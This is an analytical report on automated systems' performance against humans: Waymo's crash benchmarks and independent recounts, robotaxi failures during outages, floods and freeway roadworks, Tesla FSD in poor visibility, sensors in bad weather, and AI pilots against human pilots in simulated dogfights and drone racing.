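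For injury crashes of any severity, the counts are 183 for Waymo and 1,024 for human drivers, and the interval is much narrower, at roughly 79 to 85 per cent fewer crashes. The "100 per cent fewer" serious crashes in Atlanta is very weak evidence, because human drivers would have had only about two, and a fleet no safer than them would have a 15 per cent chance of having none.

The count of serious crashes could also rise. Waymo includes a crash only when a police report confirms a death or serious injury, and marks it "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. Two more confirmed cases would bring the count to five, still 91 per cent fewer than for human drivers.

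### Building the human benchmark

Waymo's injury rate is similar in all five areas, but the human rate in San Francisco is more than three times the rate in Phoenix. The size of Waymo's advantage in each city therefore depends heavily on how the company calculates the human benchmark.

The human crash rate is based on state records of police-reported crashes and state estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. It covers only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little for a comparison. It counts vehicles rather than crashes, because the human mileage total includes the miles of every human-driven car. A collision between two human drivers therefore counts twice, while a collision between a robotaxi and a human driver counts once for Waymo. Nationally, human drivers have 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, involving 3.3 vehicles.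 Comparing Waymo's vehicle count with the first figure would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

Waymo then adjusts the human benchmark for injury crashes that drivers never report. NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent go unreported, so Waymo counts every 68 police-reported injury crashes as 100. Waymo itself must report any crash with an alleged injury under NHTSA's Standing General Order, a federal rule for automated vehicles. Without the adjustment, the robotaxis would still have had 74 per cent fewer injury crashes, rather than 82. The confidence intervals don't account for error in the 32 per cent figure, which is a national estimate and may not fit San Francisco or Atlanta. Waymo does not make this adjustment to the benchmark for serious crashes.

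The last step adjusts for where in each city the robotaxis drive. Waymo divides each area into small cells and weights the human crash rate in each cell by the robotaxis' mileage there. Suppose people have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. They average 2.8 crashes per million miles. If robotaxis do 70 per cent of their driving downtown, the fair comparison is with people who divide their miles the same way, who would average 4.8.

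This method accounts for location well but not for time of day. Crash rates are higher late at night, and Waymo cannot adjust for that because the human mileage figures are annual averages. If robotaxis do more of their driving at night than people do, which seems likely for a taxi service, the human benchmark is too low and Waymo's advantage is larger than it appears.

### Who hits whom

Waymo counts every crash in which something hits one of its moving or stopped robotaxis, whoever was at fault, but leaves out those legally parked. The reduction in injury crashes varies a lot by type:

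| Type of injury crash | Expected from people | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Secondary, following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
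| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Waymo's robotaxis do best where the outcome depends mostly on their own driving, such as staying on the road or deciding whether to cross a junction. They do least well in front-to-rear crashes, which make up almost half of their injury crashes but only about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. A robotaxi stopped at a red light, for example, can do little to avoid being hit by a distracted driver behind it.

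Airbag records fit this explanation. Front airbags usually go off in a car that runs into something. When a human-driven vehicle is in a crash where an airbag deploys in any vehicle, one of its own airbags deploys about two-thirds of the time. For Waymo's robotaxis, this happens about one-sixth of the time.

Better evidence comes from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which separates rear-end crashes by which vehicle hit the other. It found that Waymo's vehicles ran into the car ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40 per cent less often. The second figure comes from only 13 crashes, so it could just about be due to chance. There is no sign that people hit robotaxis from behind more often than they hit other cars, though abrupt braking by robotaxis may cause individual collisions.

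An aggregate record can't show whether an attentive person would have avoided the remaining crashes. Teoh and colleagues partly addressed this question by reading the crash descriptions, and judged that Waymo's vehicle was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of 64 crashes. A later crash that also needs to be assessed individually caused minor injuries to a nine-year-old child in a school zone. The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating it.

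### From 7 million miles to 271 million

In *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues studied Waymo's first 7.14 million rider-only miles, through October 2023. They found 85 per cent fewer injury crashes and 55 per cent fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmarks. They cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from comparisons that included minor damage, because human drivers report so little of it.

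The current method dates from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a second peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers. The study covered 56.7 million miles, sorted crashes into eleven types and adjusted for location.

Waymo's injury crash rate was 85 per cent below that of human drivers in the first study and is 82 per cent below it now, with 38 times as many miles driven. The company's rate has risen from 0.41 injury crashes per million miles to 0.67, but the first figure came from about three crashes. The total mostly reflects recent versions of the cars, because more than four-fifths of the miles date from after 2024, but a bad software release that ran for a few weeks would not show up in it.

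Insurance claims provide a second kind of evidence, because they cover many crashes that are never reported to the police. Swiss Re, a reinsurance company, worked with Waymo on two studies of third-party claims, which people outside the company make for damage or injury. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76 per cent fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no bodily injury claims. Over 25.3 million miles, it had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims.

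Robotaxis are newer than most cars, and newer cars have better brakes and safety features, so the second study also compared Waymo with just the human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo still had 86 per cent fewer property claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims. Those newer human-driven cars had roughly a fifth fewer injury claims than the average car, so newness explains only a small part of the difference.

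### An independent recount

Waymo designed the benchmark, wrote the crash reports and took part in the Swiss Re studies. Quartz reported in 2026 that critics want more independent evaluations. Waymo replies that it publishes its mileage, the federal report number of each crash and the data behind the benchmark, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, removed the robotaxi crashes that people would not have bothered to report, rather than estimating how many crashes people fail to report. They started with 1,692 federal reports on all companies' Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. Merging duplicates left 977 incidents, and they discarded about a quarter of these because the automation was off, the incident was not on a public road or it was not a crash. All three researchers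 then considered whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each of the remaining 736, and the answer was yes or maybe for 159.

Of these, 64 involved Waymo vehicles with no human driver, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower (95 per cent confidence interval 60 to 75 per cent), and its rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower.

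The results varied more by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. Waymo had only 25 crashes in San Francisco, so the true reduction there could be anywhere from about 4 to 58 per cent. In Austin its rate was 3 per cent higher, but that figure is based on only two crashes.

San Francisco probably looks worse partly because of the benchmark. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo drove mostly in the dense city. The human injury rate in their benchmark is 1.27 per million miles, compared with 6.71 in Waymo's. Correcting for unreported crashes raises 1.27 to about 1.9, and most of the remaining gap presumably comes from the difference in location.

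This large gap is worth testing because San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes that Waymo would expect from human drivers. If we replace Waymo's figure for San Francisco with 1.9 and keep its figures for the other cities, the overall reduction falls from 82 per cent to about 71 per cent. The reduction is still large, even though the test is harsh on Waymo because it compares driving in a dense city partly with driving in its suburbs.

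The IIHS study is not fully independent either, because it relies on Waymo's mileage and on crash descriptions written by the operators. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify similar descriptions and found that they often leave out important facts. About 7 per cent of the crashes with a recorded injury looked too minor to report because the description didn't mention the injury. The model's classifications also tended to follow the operator's account. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other party, but the model classified only 7 that way. The human readers in the IIHS study may be harder to mislead, but they worked from the same kind of text.

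### Empty cars and sober drivers

A robotaxi on its way to pick up a customer has no occupants who could be injured. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles in their sample were empty. Jang studied several companies' driverless vehicles and found injuries in 44 per cent of crashes when the vehicle was occupied and 14 per cent when it was empty.

Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to people outside its cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. Crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle are also down by 82 per cent, which suggests that empty seats are not the main explanation. Jang's figures allow a rough check. If all of Waymo's crashes caused injuries as often as those of occupied vehicles, its 183 injury crashes would become about 285, still 72 per cent fewer than human drivers would have.

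Another objection is that the human average, which includes drunk and distracted drivers, is too low a standard. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls being safer than humans "an unlivable standard". Teoh and colleagues agree that crashing less often than humans does not by itself make a vehicle safe, but they consider the average a legitimate baseline. Waymo notes that nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for those miles.

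If excluding the worst human driving removed half of the 1,024 expected injury crashes but a negligible share of the miles, Waymo would still have 64 per cent fewer injury crashes than the remaining drivers over the same distance. To match Waymo, careful drivers would need an injury crash rate more than 80 per cent below the average, which seems unlikely because careless drivers hit even careful ones. It is therefore plausible that the robotaxis also have fewer injury crashes than careful drivers, but the record doesn't measure this directly.

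The robotaxis can call remote staff for advice, which some critics also object to. This matters little for the safety comparison because the crash record covers the whole service, including those staff. However, the record does not show how the software would do without them.

Robotaxis with 18 per cent of the human injury crash rate could drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before injury crashes increased. Waymo therefore miscalculates when it argues that extra robotaxi traffic would cancel the safety benefit only if total driving rose by more than 80 per cent.

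### Too few miles for deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes, because it has not driven far enough to detect a difference. According to the IIHS study, about 2.2 human-driven vehicles are involved in a fatal crash for every 100 million miles on these cities' ordinary roads. At that rate, human drivers would have had about one such crash over the study's 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would also have had none a third of the time.

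Human drivers would have about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo had at most three in the comparison, because its three serious crashes include any fatal ones. A fleet with the human rate would have three or fewer by chance about 15 per cent of the time. The large drop in serious injuries makes fewer deaths likely, but only if the remaining crashes are not unusually deadly.

### Other companies' robotaxis

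Waymo's results can't be extended to Level 4 vehicles in general. Companies have to report their crashes, but IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. The IIHS researchers found 50 police-reportable crashes involving vehicles from Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, and 10 involving Zoox, but could not calculate a crash rate for either company without its mileage.

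Jang compares the mix of crashes because the mileage needed to calculate crash rates is missing. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers, and the share involving a single vehicle was also much smaller. This supports the pattern in Waymo's data, but it can't show whether any company's vehicles crash less often than people do, since a fleet could have twice as many crashes of every type and still have the same mix. Waymo also accounts for 79 per cent of the driverless crashes in the sample.

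*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used mileage reported to California regulators to compare Waymo's and Cruise's Level 4 robotaxis with human Uber drivers in San Francisco. Waymo's crash rate over about a million miles was lower than the human drivers' rate, while Cruise's, over about three-quarters of a million miles, was significantly higher. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

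## Weather, floods, roadworks and power cuts

Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4, so they don't have to drive in every condition that a typically skilled person could handle. They still encounter some of those conditions, because traffic lights fail and roads flood with little warning. Several episodes from 2025 and 2026 show how the cars responded. A federal investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance software shows what can happen when a car doesn't detect that its cameras' view is impaired.

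### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. California drivers have to treat a junction whose lights are out as a four-way stop, where they stop and then take turns. This is slow on crowded streets, but an ordinary driver can do it.

Waymo's cars could usually handle dark traffic signals too. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that some of the answers came late. While they waited, cars stood at junctions or in traffic lanes.

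Even a moderate surge in requests can cause long delays. In an invented example, 20 remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they answer 40 a minute. If 60 requests a minute come in, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait 15 minutes for an answer. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), Waymo declined to tell city supervisors its ratio of remote workers to cars.

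Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reported that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. In more than 96 per cent of them, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to fetch it. At the two-minute minimum, the stops would total about 53 hours.

Waymo can now notify its whole fleet of a regional power outage, so cars at dark traffic signals don't need to request confirmation from remote workers. The company had introduced this safety check in its early days out of caution. Removing it is reasonable if the workers almost always answered yes, but Waymo's account doesn't include how often they answered no.

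### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), in which Waymo described the defect, records that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away, but nobody was hurt.

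A sensible driver would have stopped or turned round. SAE doesn't expect even a Level 5 car to cross a flooded road, but it does expect the car to perform its fallback, and this car did not. Better sensors alone would not have helped, because the car had already detected the water. The space for the cause on the form is blank. The software may have been weighing the danger of the water against the danger of being hit from behind if the car stopped on a fast road.

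Waymo's recall covered 3,791 vehicles. As a first remedy, Waymo narrowed their operational design domain (ODD). On the day of the incident, it used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. It was still developing a final remedy on 6 May.

The restriction makes the cars safer, but it also leaves them further from matching a local driver, because most roads under a flood warning never flood and people keep driving on them.

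### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars have had more trouble with roadworks on freeways. In April 2026, they drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. The report attributes this to the software failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

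Waymo restricted freeway driving and began updating the software in June. The new version was better at recognising construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the problem returned, with at least eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November, when Waymo updated the software again. Three days later, three cars entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. Another car tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic, and drove briefly onto the shoulder (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

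On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) quotes the department's finding of "an imminent hazard to public safety" and reports that the order will stand until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide. Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026) reports that the company had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas. The recall that followed covers 4,488 vehicles and had no final remedy by the end of November.

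Drivers of ordinary skill almost always stay out of coned-off lanes. Some people drive into roadworks, especially when drunk or distracted, and a count of incidents without freeway mileage can't show whether Waymo's cars do it more often. But seven cars made the same mistake in one region on one day, which is unlike human error and is the kind of shared software fault that a test of a single vehicle can miss.

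Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents, so they would not appear in its crash record. Its comparison with human drivers also leaves out freeways. As long as it hit no one, a fleet could therefore drive past road workers every night without worsening its published safety figures.

A second recall in November followed a collision at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the robotaxi had been following the officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A human driver would normally remember that the officer was still there. Waymo completed a software update for this on 6 November.

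Another repair may have failed, as in the freeway case. NHTSA is also investigating whether robotaxis kept passing stopped school buses after an update meant to prevent it.

### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a Level 2 system despite its name, so the driver has to watch the road. It relies on cameras alone. NHTSA began investigating it in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian.

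By March 2026 the agency had identified nine such crashes. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the software either failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view or gave no alert until just before the crash. In some of them, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

A late alert is of little use. The simulated driver in the UN lane-keeping rule takes 1.15 seconds to start slowing the car. At 60 mph, or about 27 metres per second, the car would travel 31 metres in that time. Someone who has trusted the software for an hour may well take longer to react.

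Tesla began developing an update to its detection of poor visibility in June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

NHTSA has since widened the investigation to 3.2 million cars. It must complete this stage before it can seek a recall, according to Chakraborty's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (2026). In July, NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asked how far the system can detect objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and requested everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla had started phasing out radar in 2021.

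Low sun dazzles people as well, though most can lower a visor and slow down. Nine crashes aren't enough to establish that FSD does worse than people in glare. NHTSA suspects that Tesla's records have missed some crashes, and it has asked for the mileage needed to calculate a rate. Each crash also involved a driver who was supposed to be watching the road, so both the software and the driver failed.

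The investigation matters for higher levels of automation too. A company can exclude fog from a Level 4 car's ODD, but the exclusion only works if the car can detect fog. If it can't, the car would keep driving with poor vision and never start its fallback, because there is no driver to notice the problem.

### What bad weather does to sensors

Most robotaxis combine cameras with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and radar, which uses radio waves. Bad weather affects the three in different ways:

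| Condition | Cameras | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | Lose detail towards the sun | Sunlight adds noise and can shorten range | Almost no effect |
| Fog | Contrast fades with distance | Echoes fade faster, and droplets cause false ones | Almost no effect |
| Heavy rain | Drops and spray blur the image | Weaker echoes, with false ones from spray | Some loss of range |
| Snow | Snow hides lane markings and can cover the lens | Flakes cause false echoes, and drifts change the shape of the road | Little effect from dry flakes, but wet snow can block the sensor |

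Fog weakens a lidar's signal more than a camera's because the lidar's light has to travel to the object and back. Engineers define visibility as the distance at which the contrast of a dark object falls to 5 per cent, so in fog with visibility V, the fraction of contrast left at distance d is about e^(−3d/V). If visibility is 100 metres, a camera gets about 22 per cent of the normal contrast from a car 50 metres away, while the lidar echo from that car falls to e^(−3), or 5 per cent, of its strength in clear air. At 100 metres, the echo falls to a quarter of 1 per cent of its clear-air strength.

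Car radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times larger than a fog droplet, so they pass through fog almost unchanged. Raindrops are large enough to weaken them noticeably. By the standard engineering formula, rain falling at 25 millimetres an hour removes about 40 per cent of the echo from a car 100 metres away. This shortens the radar's range by only about a tenth, because echoes weaken steeply with distance even in dry air.

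Radar can't fully replace the other two sensors, because it produces a much coarser picture. It can detect a lorry in thick fog but not the colour of a traffic light, and plastic cones reflect it weakly. A car relying on radar might follow the vehicle ahead safely and still miss a lane closure.

Rain can impair driver-assistance features in ordinary cars. In 2021 the American Automobile Association (AAA) tested cars with these features by spraying water on their windscreens to simulate moderate to heavy rain. At 35 mph, cars with automatic emergency braking hit a stopped vehicle in 33 per cent of runs. Cars with lane-keeping assistance crossed the lane markings in 69 per cent. The figures don't apply to robotaxis, which have more sensors and equipment to keep them clean.

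A car that can't see as far as usual may be able to slow down instead of stopping. With a half-second reaction time and gentle wet-road braking of 4 m/s², a car that can see 50 metres ahead can stop within that distance from about 65 km/h. If it can see only 25 metres, it has to slow to about 44 km/h. People also slow down in fog, though often not by enough.

### Snow and the human standard

Human drivers also do worse in bad weather, which lowers the standard a machine has to match. *Effects of Adverse Weather on Traffic Crashes* (Qiu and Nixon, 2008) combined the results of earlier studies and found that rain raised the crash rate by 71 per cent and the injury rate by 49 per cent. Snow raised them by 84 and 75 per cent.

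On these figures, if snow raised the human injury crash rate in Waymo's cities by 75 per cent, the robotaxis' rate could rise almost tenfold before it exceeded the human rate. It is unknown whether it would rise that much, because the company's comparison covers five areas where snow is rare. The calculation also assumes that the cars would keep driving in snow.

In autumn 2025 Waymo announced plans for Denver, Detroit and Minneapolis, where winters are much harder. A launch there would not alone show that the cars can drive in snow, because Waymo could suspend rides during storms, as it restricted them after the flood. Better evidence would be the number of trips the cars complete while snow is falling or lying on the road, compared with how much local people drive on the same days.

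### Dawn, dusk and turns

An early study by Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver-assistance systems with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles. It suggested that vehicles with automated driving systems had lower odds of a crash than human-driven vehicles in most similar situations, but that their odds were 5.25 times as high at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as high when turning.

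The study can't show that automated vehicles are five times as dangerous at dusk, although many readers took it to mean that. It compares crashes with other crashes and has no data on how many miles each group drove in each condition.

Suppose that people have 100 crashes by day and 5 at dusk, and that robotaxis driving the same miles have 10 by day and 2 at dusk. The robotaxis have fewer than half as many dusk crashes as people do, but their ratio of dusk to daytime crashes is four times as high (2/10 against 5/100) because they have only a tenth as many crashes by day.

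The sample also included vehicles from many companies, some of them prototypes with safety drivers. Test fleets may have driven at different times of day than ordinary motorists, which would also affect the share of crashes at dusk.

Later data contradict the result for turns, at least for Waymo. Its robotaxis have far fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers do, and Jang's comparison of crash types fits this. The result for dawn and dusk is still unsettled, and settling it would require human mileage by time of day, which Waymo's benchmark also lacks.

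### Stopping where a driver would continue

A robotaxi that pulls over safely in a cloudburst has performed its fallback, which is all that Level 4 requires. To match a human driver, it must do what a sensible person would do in the same conditions. That person would also stop at deep floodwater, but would take their turn and go at a traffic light that had lost power. A robotaxi that waits at the light for ten minutes has failed to match the driver, even if nobody gets hurt.

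Stopping when unsure is a poor policy for an automated car in a traffic lane, and it is worse when hundreds of cars stop for the same reason, whereas human-driven cars normally break down one at a time. The policy works well for one car on a quiet street, since a delay is usually better than a collision.

SFCTA reports that at least three robotaxis obstructed emergency services during the San Francisco power cut. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage. City workers also had trouble reaching Waymo, and in one case waited almost an hour for a response. A crash comparison leaves out this kind of harm, and would not have counted a patient's death in the delayed ambulance.

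Stopped robotaxis can also trap each other. According to an analysis by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, remote workers may have to free certain cars before others can move. That is difficult if the company's system treats each car independently.

Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure", according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. That fits the evidence, since the cars could cross dark junctions but there were too few people to answer their requests for help. A company's staffing can therefore determine whether a Level 4 car keeps moving.

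California has since tightened its rules. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Local officials can also order driverless vehicles out of an emergency area, and CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* reports that the vehicles must leave within two minutes.

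These rules would have helped in December, but they depend on communications that a larger disaster might cut. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the San Francisco outage also knocked out mobile networks, and warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could be a danger in an earthquake, flood or fire. A car that has lost its connection can't receive an order to leave, so it would have to recognise the emergency and clear the road by itself, as drivers do when they hear a siren.

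## AI pilots against human pilots

Waymo compares its cars with millions of drivers who never took part in a test. Air combat and drone racing allow a more direct comparison because a machine and a skilled pilot do the same task at the same time.

### Five simulated dogfights

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials. Eight teams had written software to fly a simulated F-16 in a dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft whose pilots can see each other. The winning program came from Heron Systems, which had 30 employees according to The War Zone's *AI Claims “Flawless Victory” Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight* (2020).

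Heron's software then fought a human F-16 pilot with the call sign "Banger". He had more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft and had recently graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. The software won 5–0, and the Center for Public Integrity reports that Banger never fired a shot.

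In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021) describe the rules and their own entry for Lockheed Martin, which came second. An aircraft damaged its opponent by keeping it inside a narrow cone in front of its own nose, 500 to 3,000 feet away. Damage built up four times as fast at 1,000 feet as at 2,500. An aircraft that flew below 1,000 feet lost, and a fight undecided after five minutes was a draw. Lockheed's software also beat a graduate of the instructor course 5–0.

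The software had several advantages. The simulator gave it the exact position, speed and orientation of both aircraft, with no sensor noise, and the software could adjust the controls 50 times a second. Banger wore a virtual-reality headset and used a joystick. Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* (2020) notes that the organisers could only partly simulate perfect information for him. According to Aviation Today (2020), an Air Force weapons school graduate who co-hosted the event called the software's aim "superhuman" but said the simulation was far from real combat training.

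Lockheed's software also took head-on shots, which Air Force training rules forbid because the aircraft might collide. If two jets each fly toward the other at 500 mph, the distance between them shrinks from 3,000 feet to 500 in 1.7 seconds, and they would collide about a third of a second later. The software could adjust its aim 85 times in those 1.7 seconds. A pilot who has spent a career avoiding such passes would be reluctant to try one, even in a simulator. The scoring that Pope and colleagues describe penalized an aircraft only for gunfire and low altitude, not for a near miss.

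The lack of fear matters less if the goal is an uncrewed aircraft, since an air force might accept the risk of losing one. Perfect information is a more serious problem, because no real aircraft has it.

Five wins are also weak statistical evidence. Software that won only 55 per cent of its fights would win five in a row about 5 per cent of the time. Banger's failure to fire a single shot is better evidence of a large gap, but only for one pilot in one simulator. DARPA's programme manager warned that the software might have been exploiting a "weird digital artifact", according to The Next Web (2020).

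Pope and colleagues had a related problem when they moved their software to a different type of graphics chip. Its outputs changed by about one part in a million, and the differences built up over thousands of steps and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team fixed this by cutting off the extra decimal places.

### The X-62A

DARPA moved the work to a real aircraft, the X-62A, in December 2022 (DARPA, *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*, 2023). The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that engineers can reprogram to test new flight software. In September 2023, it flew dogfights against ordinary F-16s with human pilots.

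Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the software had consistently beaten human pilots in simulation. But the simulated aircraft could not break, so the software had never had to stay within the limits of a real airframe. Engineers added those limits before the live flights, in which the X-62A began with defensive manoeuvres and gradually moved on to attacking.

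The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base. Aerospace America reports that engineers often made changes overnight and uploaded them while the aircraft was taxiing or already in the air. The X-62A has a "safety trip" system that disconnects the experimental software and returns control to the pilots if the aircraft goes outside set limits, so its safety did not depend on the new software being correct. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits this system with letting the team fly updated software within hours. The team also tested the software in simulation before flying it, and two pilots on board could take over.

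They never had to, and Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that the software followed all the training rules. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other when flying nose to nose. These accounts don't explain how the team checked that each rule was followed, for example from recorded positions or from the pilots' judgement. They also don't report how often the human opponents broke a rule, so we can't tell from them whether the software followed the rules more consistently than a person.

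Twenty-one flights without a takeover are encouraging, but software that needs takeovers on as many as 13 per cent of its flights could plausibly produce the same record. The software also changed frequently between the first flight and the last, which weakens the evidence further. A takeover count also measures safety rather than skill, since the software could lose every dogfight without endangering anyone.

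The results of the real dogfights are classified. The head of the Air Force Test Pilot School said only that the software "performed well in general". The only public score is from the simulated fights, where the software had unrealistic advantages.

### Uncrewed combat aircraft

The US Air Force plans to buy more than a thousand uncrewed aircraft to fly alongside its fighters. Novelly (2026), in *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*, reports that six other companies will compete to write the software.

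The software is also moving from one unusual test aircraft to standard F-16s. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI system had flown one with a pilot on board, who could switch between human and AI control. The next tests will involve several aircraft fighting beyond visual range, where the pilot sees the enemy only through sensors, which may be wrong or jammed. DARPA's programme manager said that "many hard questions remain" about how such software would perform in war.

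Neither announcement includes a comparison with human pilots. A fair comparison would be with a human wingman, who has to dogfight but also join a formation, understand changed orders, notice a failing engine and land in bad weather. Winning a dogfight therefore could not place an aircraft at the top of the Air Force's old ten-step scale, which graded drones against all of a pilot's functions. It also wouldn't settle whether the aircraft may fire without a person's approval, which depends on rules on the use of force.

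### Swift and the champions

Drone racing provides more open evidence, because organisers usually publish the times. Pilots steer a drone through a series of gates at up to 100 mph, wearing goggles that show live video from a camera on the drone.

Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, tested an autonomous drone called Swift against three human champions. Each race was three laps of a 75-metre track with seven gates, and the drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion. The champions had a week to practise.

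| Opponent | Races | Won by Swift |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 25 | 15 |

Swift also recorded the fastest race, half a second faster than the best human time. But if two racers were evenly matched, a given one would still win at least 15 of 25 races about 21 per cent of the time. The results show that Swift raced at the champions' level, but not that it would usually beat them.

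Swift took 40 milliseconds to respond to its sensors, compared with about 220 for an expert pilot, and it left the starting podium 120 milliseconds earlier on average. It could also measure its own acceleration, which a pilot on the ground cannot feel. However, the pilots' cameras refreshed four times as often as Swift's.

Of Swift's ten losses, four came from hitting the opponent's drone, four from hitting a gate and only two from being slower. Swift had no information about its opponent and always flew for the fastest expected time, while a human pilot with a clear lead could slow down to avoid crashing. Human pilots could also keep racing after a crash if the drone still worked, which Swift had not learned to do.

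### Abu Dhabi in 2025 and 2026

Swift's developers tuned its training with measurements from motion-capture cameras they had installed at the race track, but Swift didn't use the cameras during races. In April 2025 the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League held a contest that banned such equipment. The organisers supplied each AI team with a drone that had one forward-facing camera and motion sensors.

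MonoRace, a system from Delft University of Technology, beat three human world champions in the knockout rounds (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026, *MonoRace*). *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes this as the first win by an AI-controlled drone over a human pilot in an international race.

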